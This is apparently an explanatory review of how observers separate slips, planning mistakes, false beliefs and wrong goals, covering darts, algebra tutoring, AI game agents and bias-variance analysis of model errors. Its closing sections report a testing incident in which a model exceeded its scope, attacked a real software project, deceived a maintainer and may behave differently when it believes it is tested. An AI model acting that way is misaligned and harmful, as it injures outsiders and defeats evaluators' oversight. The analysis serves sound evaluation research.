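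*A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing* (Clark, Vigly and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the theory that needs only limited computation. Its program reads one word at a time and uses a particle filter, as some of the goal-inference models do, to keep 64 guesses about the intended sentence and the errors made. It can treat a word as correct, inserted, skipped or substituted in one of three ways. Without being fitted to human data, the program reproduced the difference between missing and extra words. It did less well on sentences where the subject and verb disagree and a reader could change either. Its preferences on these correlated with people's at 0.48, compared with 0.83 between two halves of the human data. The program analyses each sentence separately, so it cannot carry what it learns about a source's errors over to the next sentence.

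Brain recordings suggest that readers make at least some corrections as they read. Gibson's talk describes an experiment in which 24 people read sentences about a storyteller who could turn any incident into an amusing "antidote", "anecdotes" or "hearse". The first two are close to the expected "anecdote", and both produced a brain response called the P600. "Hearse" is just as wrong, but it doesn't resemble any word the writer might have meant, and it produced a different response associated with unexpected words. Surprise alone would not explain that pattern, although it could explain many of the brain responses to other people's wrong actions.

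Shortcuts also don't easily explain why readers' corrections depended on the errors they had seen in other sentences. If readers simply assumed the most likely event, there would be no reason for one group to restore missing words and another to undo swaps. But Ryskin and colleagues asked their readers to look for errors, and careful editing may involve reasoning that people skip when they read for pleasure.

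### Wrong words and faulty plans

Correcting a wrong word is much like correcting a slip, because the speaker had a good sentence in mind but said something else. A missing word could be a slip or a small lapse, and the reader of a transcript can't tell which. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that word swaps may arise when a speaker plans the word order, but even then the speaker intended the right sentence and failed to produce it.

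A planning mistake is different because the sentence comes out as intended. Suppose a passer-by wants to help a driver reach the station. If he means to say "left" and says "right", the noisy-channel formula can help her recover the word. If he describes a route that goes down a footpath, she can use the formula to infer correctly that he meant every word, but she still won't reach the station. To infer that he wanted to help, she would need a second model of how people choose, sometimes badly, what to say to get what they want.

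Isolated sentences also lack the later behaviour that helps to identify a planning mistake, such as turning round after a long detour. Conversations contain something similar when a speaker abandons a sentence halfway through and starts again. Upadhye and colleagues excluded repairs in which the speaker might have restructured the sentence, to study single wrong words.

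## Estimating error types from records of human performance

In the reading experiments, the speaker's meaning was unknown. In a game or a school exercise, the goal is usually clear, because the darts player wants points and the student wants to solve the equation. An algorithm can therefore assume the goal and use a long record of someone's performance to estimate the sources of their errors. Researchers have tried this with throwing and algebra.

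### Aim and accuracy in darts

A darts player can score badly by missing a good target, which is a slip, or by aiming at a poor one, which is a planning mistake. An unsteady hand is a more mechanical kind of slip than most of those Norman describes. If the player announced every target, an observer could separate the two errors by measuring how far each dart landed from its target. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) studies the harder case, where the observer knows where each dart lands and what every part of the board is worth, but not where the player was aiming.

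They estimate two numbers for each player. The first, σ, is the spread of the player's throws around the target. The second, λ, measures how reliably the player chooses good targets, and does the same job as β in the Boltzmann model:

P(t | σ, λ) ∝ exp(λ × V(t, σ)).

Here V(t, σ) is the average score from aiming at target t with a spread of σ. A small, valuable target may suit a player with a small spread but be a poor choice for one with a large spread, so a player who aims at a large, safe area may be choosing well.

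The algorithm keeps a grid of candidate pairs, with 33 values of σ and 33 of λ for a full dartboard, and starts by treating them all as equally probable. When a dart lands at x, it updates each pair:

new belief in (σ, λ) ∝ old belief in (σ, λ) × Σₜ P(t | σ, λ) × P(x | t, σ).

For each pair, the method multiplies the probability that such a player would aim at a given target by the probability that a throw aimed there would land at x, using a bell curve of width σ centred on the target. It then adds up these products over all possible targets to include every combination of aim and miss that could have put the dart at x.

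### A poor throw and a poor target

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A board has two squares, one worth 2 points and the other worth 1. Players always aim at one of the squares and hit the other if they miss. Ann misses 5% of the time and has a λ of 1, while Ben misses 30% of the time and has a λ of 9, so Ann throws more accurately but Ben is better at choosing where to aim.

Ann scores 1.95 points on average when she aims at the 2-point square and 1.05 when she aims at the 1-point square. The difference is 0.9, so she aims at the 1-point square with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), or 0.289. Ben's averages are 1.7 and 1.3, so he aims at the 1-point square with probability 1 / (1 + exp(9 × 0.4)), or 0.027. A dart now lands in the 1-point square.

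| Player | Poor target, accurate throw | Good target, missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.289 × 0.95 = 0.275 | 0.711 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.31 |
| Ben | 0.027 × 0.70 = 0.019 | 0.973 × 0.30 = 0.292 | 0.31 |

If Ann threw the dart, it probably landed there because she chose poorly, and if Ben threw it, probably because he threw poorly, but both players were equally likely to land it there. An observer who initially thought either player equally likely to have thrown it would therefore still think so. Watching a thousand more throws at this board would hardly help the observer tell them apart, because both players are also equally likely to hit the 2-point square.

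Ann and Ben are easy to tell apart on a board with a wide strip worth nothing between the squares, where a missed dart lands next to its target and scores zero. Ann still aims at the 1-point square fairly often and hits it on about 26% of her throws. Ben hardly ever aims there and can no longer hit it by accident, so he hits it on only about 0.1% of his. A dart in that square is therefore about 200 times as likely to be Ann's as Ben's, while a dart in the strip just beside the 2-point square is about eight times as likely to be Ben's. Throwing errors depend on distance and errors of choice depend on the points at stake, so a varied series of boards can distinguish the two kinds of error. In one of their tests, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera shuffled the numbers on the dartboard before every throw.

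The example also shows why the algorithm stores beliefs about pairs of throwing and choosing skill. After the first board, the observer knows that the player either throws badly or chooses badly. Separate beliefs about each skill would lose this connection, and the observer could not make full use of later throws.

### How much joint estimation helps

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the method on thousands of simulated players whose true spread they knew. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating that spread after 1,000 throws at shuffled dartboards. The boards had a radius of 170 millimetres, and the players' spreads ranged from about 3 to 150 millimetres. The method in the second column infers spread from a player's average score, assuming that players always choose the best target.

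| How the player chooses targets | Assuming perfect choices | Separate beliefs about σ and λ | Joint beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best one | 4.2 mm | 7.3 mm | 5.1 mm |
| By the Boltzmann model | 26 mm | 26 mm | 5.7 mm |
| The best one or a random one | 20 mm | 26 mm | 7.2 mm |
| So as to hide its skill | 26 mm | 19 mm | 15 mm |

If players choose perfectly, assuming that they do is slightly more accurate than joint estimation. If they don't, an observer who assumes it has to attribute their low scores to bad throwing, and joint estimation does much better. Joint estimation also works well for players who choose the best target or a random one, so the model of how people choose does not have to be exactly right.

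The players in the last row want to disguise how well they throw as well as score points. They aim as far as they can from the best target while still earning a fixed share of the best possible average score. The algorithm assumes that they want only points, and its error is two to three times as large for them as for the other imperfect players.

Estimates of λ were less reliable. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera convert λ to a scale on which 0 means choosing targets at random and 1 means always choosing the best. For the Boltzmann players at the shuffled boards, the typical error on this scale was about 0.35. The estimates were worst for players with a spread above 100 millimetres. Their darts scatter so widely that the landing points contain little information about the target, which can hide bad choices. Bad choices had little effect on the estimates of spread. In another version of darts,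 in which players count down from 201 to exactly zero on a standard board, the typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was only about 0.09.

The method also assumes that throwing errors average out to zero and have the same spread for every target. A player who always pulls to the left could therefore seem to be choosing targets on the left. Players must also know their own precision. A player who wrongly believes she throws accurately will aim at targets that are too small for her, and the algorithm would probably count this as poor choice. The method has no separate term for lapses, so if a player forgets that the last dart in the countdown has to land in a double-scoring region, that would also look like a bad choice of target.

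### Baseball pitchers

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera then applied the method to professional baseball, where nobody records where the pitcher was aiming. They chose the ten pitchers who gave up the fewest walks per inning in the 2021 Major League season and the ten who gave up the most. A walk lets the batter go to first base after four pitches that miss the strike zone and that the batter doesn't swing at, so pitchers who can hit their targets should give up fewer walks.

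The algorithm examined up to 1,000 fastballs of each type for each pitcher. A model from earlier work estimated the value of every possible pitch location against each batter. The algorithm had no information about walks, yet it estimated a spread of 0.64 to 0.73 feet for the ten pitchers with few walks and 0.75 to 0.97 feet for the ten with many.

This was an easy test, because the pitchers came from the two extremes and pitchers whose throws scatter widely tend to miss the strike zone. The method that assumes perfect choices also separated the groups completely, so the baseball results do not show that joint estimation is better.

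The estimates of choice are harder to judge, and Archibald and Nieves-Rivera know of no baseball statistic that could check them. On the scale from random to perfect, all 20 pitchers scored between 86% and 98.5%. Six of the ten best were in the group that gave away the most walks, including the two pitchers with the widest estimated spread. These six may make excellent decisions, but their scores may also be inaccurate, since in the simulations, estimates of choice were least accurate for wild throwers. The estimates also depend on the separate model correctly representing what pitchers want. For example, a sensible plan to throw one ball wide so that the next is harder to hit will look like a mistake if the model values only the first throw.

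Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, drop two of the assumptions by allowing a player's errors to be larger in one direction than another and skill to change during the record, as when a pitcher tires. For darts, describing the shape of the errors then takes three numbers instead of one. A grid with 33 values for each of these numbers and for λ would need nearly 1.2 million combinations instead of 1,089. They therefore use a particle filter, as some goal-inference models do, and make small random changes to the particles so that the estimated skills can change over time.

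### Wrong rules in algebra

Throwing has only two sources of error in this model, but a student solving an equation can go wrong in many ways. Many tutoring programs ignore the differences. A common method estimates whether students have mastered a skill from their right and wrong answers. According to *Time-dependant Bayesian knowledge tracing*, this method allows for a "slip", in which a student knows the answer but gets it wrong by accident. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the student slipped or what kind of slip it was.

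In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths look at each line of a student's working. Their model treats solving an equation much as Baker and colleagues treated walking through a maze. The current equation is the student's position, and the possible moves are to shift a term across the equals sign, multiply, divide, combine two terms, multiply out a bracket or stop. Stopping at a solved equation earns a reward, stopping anywhere else brings a penalty, and every step carries a small penalty. The model takes this goal as given and estimates six things about the student.

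| What the model estimates | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| How often the student moves a term without changing its sign | 2x + 3 = 6 becomes 2x = 6 + 3 |
| How often the student multiplies by a coefficient instead of dividing | 5x = 1 becomes x = 5 |
| How often the student multiplies only the first term in a bracket | 4(x + 3) becomes 4x + 3 |
| Whether the student combines unlike terms | 1 + 3x becomes 4x |
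| How often the student gets a calculation wrong | −3 + 5 + x becomes −2 + x |
| How efficiently the student chooses steps | 3x + 5x + 4 = 2 becomes 3x + 4 = −5x + 2 |

The first four are wrong rules, and a student who believes one and applies it makes a planning mistake. The fifth covers arithmetic errors, which may come from a slip or a gap in knowledge. The last is the β of the Boltzmann model. Its example is mathematically correct but moves a term away from another that it should be combined with.

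The model sees the lines a student writes but not the operations behind them. For each pair of lines, it therefore adds up the probabilities of all the operations that could lead from one to the next:

P(next line | line, θ) = Σₐ P(a | line, θ) × P(next line | line, a, θ),

where θ stands for the six estimates and a for an operation. It multiplies these probabilities over all the student's work and combines them with a prior that favours students who know the rules.

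### One wrong line

The slides for Rafferty and colleagues' paper give the example of a student who rewrites 3(2 + 5x) as 6 + 5x instead of 6 + 15x. The student may have multiplied only the first term in the bracket, or tried to multiply both and calculated 3 × 5 as 5. Both explanations start with the decision to multiply out the bracket, so the probability of that decision cancels when comparing them.

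Suppose the student uses the wrong rule a quarter of the time and gets one calculation in twenty wrong, and that one wrong answer in ten to 3 × 5 is 5. The probabilities are then:

- Wrong rule, with 3 × 2 calculated correctly: 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24.
- Right rule, with 3 × 2 correct and 3 × 5 wrong: 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0036.

The wrong rule is about 67 times as likely. If the student had written 6 + 10x, that rule could not have produced the line, and an arithmetic error would be the natural explanation. A program that checked only whether the line was correct would treat the two cases alike.

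An error rate of 0.25 is a realistic starting point. *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2015) uses a beta prior with parameters 1 and 3, which puts the average rate of each such error at 0.25. After k uses of the wrong rule in n brackets, the estimated rate is (1 + k) / (4 + n). One clear use in the first bracket raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.40. If the student makes the same error in the next three brackets, it rises to 0.63, and if the next three are correct, it returns to 0.25.

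We cannot tell from the model why the student skipped the second multiplication. The student may know the rule but have forgotten to finish, which would be a lapse. Observing more problems helps, since a student who firmly believes a wrong rule should apply it every time. But Rafferty and Griffiths represent the rules as probabilities because earlier research found that students apply wrong rules inconsistently. A student with an error rate of one in five may therefore have half-learned the rule, or may know it and be careless.

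Students also skip lines, so one written step may contain several operations. When no single operation explains a step, the model tries sequences of them. It can then account for more of the students' work, but with more ambiguity about what went wrong.

### Testing the diagnoses

In *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, Rafferty and Griffiths first tested the model on simulated students. The median difference from the true value was less than 0.1 for five of the six estimates and less than 0.25 for efficiency, which has a wider range.

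People recruited online then solved 20 equations. The model could interpret over 98% of their steps, and its interpretations of a sample of steps generally agreed with those of human readers. People the model rated as weak at arithmetic tended to do worse on a separate arithmetic test. This result is stronger evidence than the high interpretation rate, because the model can interpret a step by finding any operation that could have produced it. However, the test checks only one of the six estimates. Later experiments in *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (2020) found the model's assessments consistent with those of experienced teachers.

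Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2019), in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, applied the approach to fractions, using two existing sets of students' answers to estimate how strongly each student tended towards two particular wrong rules. The results agreed with classifications people had made by hand. Listing the possible misunderstandings is the most laborious part of moving to a new subject. The 2020 paper reduces that work by borrowing the list from an existing model of fraction errors.

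Timing could add evidence. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* describes a model of children's arithmetic that uses accuracy and response times to estimate whether a child counted, remembered the answer or broke the sum into easier parts. The model has separate parameters for choosing a strategy and for carrying it out.

Other researchers train programs to recognise misunderstandings directly, without modelling planning. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a contest that over 1,850 teams entered. The best programs scored above 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that rewards placing the right category high among three guesses. Such a program may be more practical in a classroom, but a high score shows only that it can reproduce the contest's categories, not that those categories correspond to separate causes of error.

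### A trial of personalised feedback

If the diagnoses are useful, students should learn more from lessons based on them. To test this, Rafferty and colleagues recruited 200 adults online, of whom 164 finished the study. In the first session, participants solved 24 equations. In the second, they watched a short video and practised one skill, which was the one the model had rated weakest for some participants and a random one for the rest. In the third, everyone solved another 24 equations.

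The average number of correct answers rose from 12.4 to 16.6, but people who received personalised lessons did not improve reliably more than the others. Every group in the study received a lesson, so practice may explain some of the overall improvement.

Personalisation probably mattered little for the 35% of participants who, by the researchers' standard, had already mastered all five skills covered by the lessons, or for the 14% who had mastered none. Among the 51% with some strong and some weak skills, those given personalised lessons got 5.3 more equations right than before, compared with 3.0 for those given random lessons. This is encouraging because the type of lesson was still assigned at random within this group. But the researchers looked at this group after finding no overall benefit, and with a slightly stricter definition of mastery the difference was no longer statistically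 reliable (4.2 against 2.7).

None of the lessons addressed inefficient choice of steps. A low efficiency score can mean that a student plans badly or often gives up. A student who gives up may want to be finished more than to find x, and a lesson in planning would not change that.

### Why a known goal makes the difference

Both methods assume that the person has a particular goal and attribute every departure from it to some kind of error. If that assumption is right, varied tasks can reveal whether the cause is inaccurate throwing, a poor choice of target or a misunderstood rule of algebra. But the methods report errors that the person did not make if the assumed goal is wrong, as it is for the student who gives up and the darts player who hides their skill.

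The methods need a known goal because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone cannot determine both what someone wants and how they err. Ann's darts in the 1-point square are evidence of poor choice only because the observer knows that she values 2 points more than 1. An observer who did not know what the squares were worth to her could not rule out that she likes hitting both.

Most observers have the reverse problem. The neighbour and the colleague in the corridor have a rough idea of how often people make mistakes, and want to know the goal. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera suggest that once an observer knows an agent's skills, it may be possible to estimate the agent's rewards. The colleague could similarly combine the two kinds of inference by watching the man on errands with a known destination, counting how often he sets off in the wrong direction, and using that rate instead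 of an assumed one to infer his goal when he next steps out of the lift. But the rate would have to carry over from one task to another, and it may not, because the man may know the way to the post room better than the way to the coffee.

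## Separating errors from wrong goals in AI agents

Researchers can restore the situation in which an AI agent went wrong and rerun it as often as they like, whereas a person can't be put back in the same situation unchanged. They can also change one sentence of the agent's instructions to see what difference it makes. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so the record may contain a plan to compare with the action. All this evidence still needs interpreting, because written reasoning is itself a kind of behaviour, and a failure that recurs in every run could come from a wrong goal or from the same error made every time.

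### Players who think aloud

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of people and large language models in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules, and what counts as winning, by trying things. The researchers recorded people talking continuously as they played and analysed 144 completed games from 64 of them. They compared these with 119 completed games by language models whose developers had published the models' reasoning and notes. The models ran inside harnesses, programs that supply extras such as memory and planning tools.

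Under the labelling rules, a wrong belief is a conclusion about the game that the player has accepted but the game's behaviour contradicts. A guess the player is still testing doesn't count. A planning failure is an attempt that misses an explicit goal or subgoal. An execution error is an input that differs from the one the player intended, such as a click just outside a button.

| Error | People (later corrected) | Models (later corrected) |
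|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 15 (11) | 593 (451) |
| Planning failure | 1,002 (916) | 822 (728) |
| Execution error | 136 (134) | 7 (6) |

Execution errors make up about 12% of the human players' errors and 0.5% of the models'. This is partly because models send their commands as text and can't miss a button. An observer who used a slip rate from human players would expect far too many slips from these agents.

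The difference in wrong beliefs is harder to interpret. Models write down their conclusions in notes and code, where researchers can check them, but people leave many of theirs unspoken, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It seems very unlikely that people held only 15 wrong beliefs in 144 games whose rules nobody had explained.

"Planning failure" also includes failures that weren't caused by planning mistakes. In one example, a player puts an orange object in place, then moves a yellow one and finds the orange one moves with it. The plan was sensible for someone who didn't know the two were linked, so the error was in the player's beliefs. Other failed attempts were probably experiments, because 28% of people's actions served both to pursue a goal and to gather information.

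The data has no label for lapses, and the closest thing to one is a model abandoning a rule it had already worked out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of 221 such rules in its standard set-up, but only 4 of 132 in a set-up that preserved more of its reasoning between steps. This looks like forgetting, although the two set-ups also gave the researchers different amounts of evidence to judge.

Sometimes the player had no settled goal for an observer to infer. Liu and colleagues counted 57 cases where people had not worked out what a level required, and 83 where models had not. The player still wanted to win, but an observer can infer little from that about the purpose of a particular move.

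The researchers checked samples of their other labels by hand. The labels for when players recognised a rule were correct in 97 of 100 cases, and the labels for the purposes of actions were correct in all 30. They report no such check for the error labels, so the counts in the table are best treated as rough.

### Blaming the earliest faulty stage

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for slips in *V-ICAL Bench*, a test of whether AI agents can learn to play simple video games from demonstration videos. They had another AI model audit 1,026 attempts by three models. For each attempt, the auditor identifies the behaviour that most harmed the result, then checks four stages in order: learning the rules from the video, reading the current screen, planning, and submitting the action. It attributes the problem to the earliest stage with a fault that affected the result.

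Submitting the wrong action is close to a slip. The auditor may attribute an error to this stage only if the agent's response or surrounding behaviour gives independent evidence that its plan was sound. The table gives the percentage of attempts assigned to each stage, with every game weighted equally.

| Model | Learning the rules | Reading the screen | Planning | Submitting the action | No fault that mattered |
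|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 10.8 | 27.6 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 2.7 | 24.1 | 40.9 | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 14.4 | 44.6 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 15.9 |

Slips are again very rare, but the procedure makes them hard to record. Each attempt gets only one label, the auditor ignores errors that the agent corrected, and a fault at any earlier stage takes precedence. The answer format could also make a slip look like a faulty plan. Agents had to give their action on the first line and could explain it only afterwards, so an agent that had picked the wrong action might then write a justification for it. This should be less of a problem for models that displayed their thinking before answering, because the auditor saw that thinking too.

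To check the auditor, human reviewers labelled 333 of the attempts without seeing its verdicts. They chose the same stage as the auditor in 315 cases, or 94.6%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.925. This agreement is high, but the reviewers followed the same written rules as the auditor, so it is better evidence that the rules are clear than that they identify the true cause. It also provides little evidence about slips, because the reviewers found only three.

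### Labels from video alone

A robot's control program usually outputs no explanation of its intentions, so *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) labelled robots' errors from the task instruction and what was visible on video. The study tested whether a control program fails in the same way in scenes generated by a world model as it does in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. World models are AI systems that predict what a robot would see after each action, so developers can use them to try out a control program without running the robot.

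A failure counts as a planning failure if the robot chooses an inappropriate target or subgoal or does things in the wrong order, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside. It counts as an execution failure if the robot attempts a suitable subgoal but doesn't achieve it, for example by closing its gripper beside the handle of a mug. Two experts labelled every confirmed failure and agreed 92% of the time, and a third settled the rest. They could label the type indeterminate if the decisive moment was hidden.

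Zhang and colleagues sensibly state that the labels do not establish causes inside the control program. Under their rules, a robot that reaches for the basket instead of the cloth has a planning failure. But the video would look the same if the program had selected the cloth and something later sent the arm to the basket, which would be a slip.

The labels can still describe a stable pattern. When the researchers reran five control programs from the same starting scenes in one of the simulators, the frequencies of planning and execution failures changed by an average of 6 percentage points. In the world models, they changed by 16 to 34 points. A developer could therefore use the labels to compare programs without knowing why any of them failed.

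These studies have very different evidence for intention. Liu and colleagues could use what players said or wrote during the game. Fan and colleagues also used written reasoning, but required support for the plan before attributing an error to its execution. Zhang and colleagues had to infer the subgoal from the robot's movements. The robot study therefore requires the most inference from behaviour to intention, and its labels are also the most modest.

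All three studies assume that the agent is trying to do the task, and none has a separate label for an agent pursuing a different goal. In V-ICAL Bench, agents have to learn the objective from the videos, so an agent that learned the wrong objective would count as having failed to learn the rules. An agent with the right objective but a false belief about how the game works would get the same label. Like the studies of darts and algebra, these three studies can sort errors only once the goal is given.

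### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach wrong goals more directly, by asking whether a model fails in the same way each time. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors are entirely inconsistent.

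The simplest case is a task that the model either passes, scoring 1, or fails, scoring 0. If it passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. A model that fails one run in ten has an error of 0.10, with 0.01 from bias² and 0.09 from variance, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 90%. A model that fails nine runs in ten has an incoherence of 10%. When a task is scored only as pass or fail, incoherence therefore equals the success rate. It is more informative when there are several possible wrong answers, because it then also depends on whether the model keeps choosing the same one.

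Hägele and colleagues interpret failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". They compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on programming tasks and on science, general-knowledge and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

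Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they tended to make less consistent errors, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance without changing bias, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a file.

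Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They also warn that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

### Other sources of bias

The results on consistency are useful, but the link between bias and a wrong objective is much weaker. Suppose a man gets a drink every morning, and his colleague counts each trip to the tea as an error because the man is supposed to want coffee.

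| The man | Trips to the tea | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants tea | 100% | 0% |
| Wants coffee but always reverses his plan | 100% | 0% |
| Wants coffee and believes it is on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Wants coffee and slips one morning in twenty | 5% | 95% |
| Wants coffee and reverses three plans in ten | 30% | 70% |
| Wants tea one morning in five, otherwise coffee | 20% | 80% |

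A different goal, a fixed planning mistake and a fixed false belief (the first three rows) all produce pure bias. A slip, an occasional planning mistake and an occasional change of goal (the last three) produce mostly variance. The split between bias and variance therefore separates errors by how regularly they recur, regardless of their source.

Many questions in Hägele and colleagues' own tests show the difficulty. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times, the most natural explanation is that it has the chemistry wrong. In a robotics example from WorldFailBench, one control program always succeeded in adjusting a bottle at one angle and always failed when the researchers turned the bottle another 20 degrees. All of the error at the second angle is bias, but nobody would conclude that the program had a different objective there.

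Hägele and colleagues partly allow for this by dividing bias into two components. The first is the gap between the objective developers intended and the one they trained the model on. The second is the average gap between the training objective and the model's behaviour, which would include any error the model makes consistently. They believe the first component was negligible in their tasks. If so, the bias they measured is mostly the second component, and it could consist largely of false beliefs and planning mistakes.

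The main finding still holds despite this objection. If long tasks lead to inconsistent failures, a single fixed goal explains them poorly. But the model could still pursue a wrong goal in some runs and not in others, and an average over runs would hide this.

### A belief-correction test after a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered a case of this kind in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked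 a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action directed at real people and organisations, which is hard to explain as a series of slips. The attacks look like accidents if we score each run only by whether the model stayed within scope, because 79% of the error is then variance.

A more plausible excuse is that the model may have falsely believed the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure how far the model had believed this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a precedent in four other incidents, where testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without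 internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Even in those incidents, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

AISI could test the excuse by correcting the model's belief, as the colleague does by calling out that the coffee is on the right. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have attacked less often, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

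As in the corridor, this is evidence against a false belief only to the extent that the model would have accepted the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model attacks in 20% of runs without the correction and in 20 of 100 runs with it. If a model acting on a false belief would accept the correction 90% of the time and then hold back, we would expect only two attacks in the 100 corrected runs, and the result would favour the other explanations by trillions to one. If it would accept the correction only 10% of the time, we would expect 18 attacks, and the result would favour the other explanations by 1.1 to 1.

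The model may not always have accepted the correction that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays as simulated copies of the original test. The people in them were simulated, so the correction was untrue, and a model that noticed signs of this had grounds to ignore it. But the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. A false belief does not explain that combination well, unless the model answered the question on one assumption and acted on another.

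Even if the model fully accepted the correction, several explanations remain. It might have known that the person was real but wrongly believed that the exercise permitted the attack. It might have failed to consider the harm while absorbed in the task, even though it recognised the harm when asked, much as a person can forget a promise they would remember if reminded. Or it might have wanted to complete the exercise and cared too little about harming outsiders. Only the last explanation involves a different goal in the sense used here, and it doesn't require any wish to do harm.

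Further replays could help separate these explanations. Telling the model explicitly that the exercise did not permit actions against outsiders would address a false belief about permission. Asking it about harm just before the attack would address a failure to consider harm. If the model took in both the statement and the question and still attacked as often, low concern for outsiders would become a much more likely explanation.

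Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment also found severe overreach. The dishonesty makes some innocent explanations less likely, since a model that thought the maintainer had agreed to take part would have had little reason to deceive them. The model could still have believed that the maintainer was fictional, because deceiving a fictional person might seem to be part of the exercise.

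The behaviour of newer Claude models is just as hard to interpret. They attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness of the test explains it, the models may behave differently when they don't think they are being tested.

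Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. That seems right as long as there is doubt about whether the model believes this. An evaluator who accepted every such statement as an excuse could explain away any attack, including one by a model that would do the same thing outside a test.
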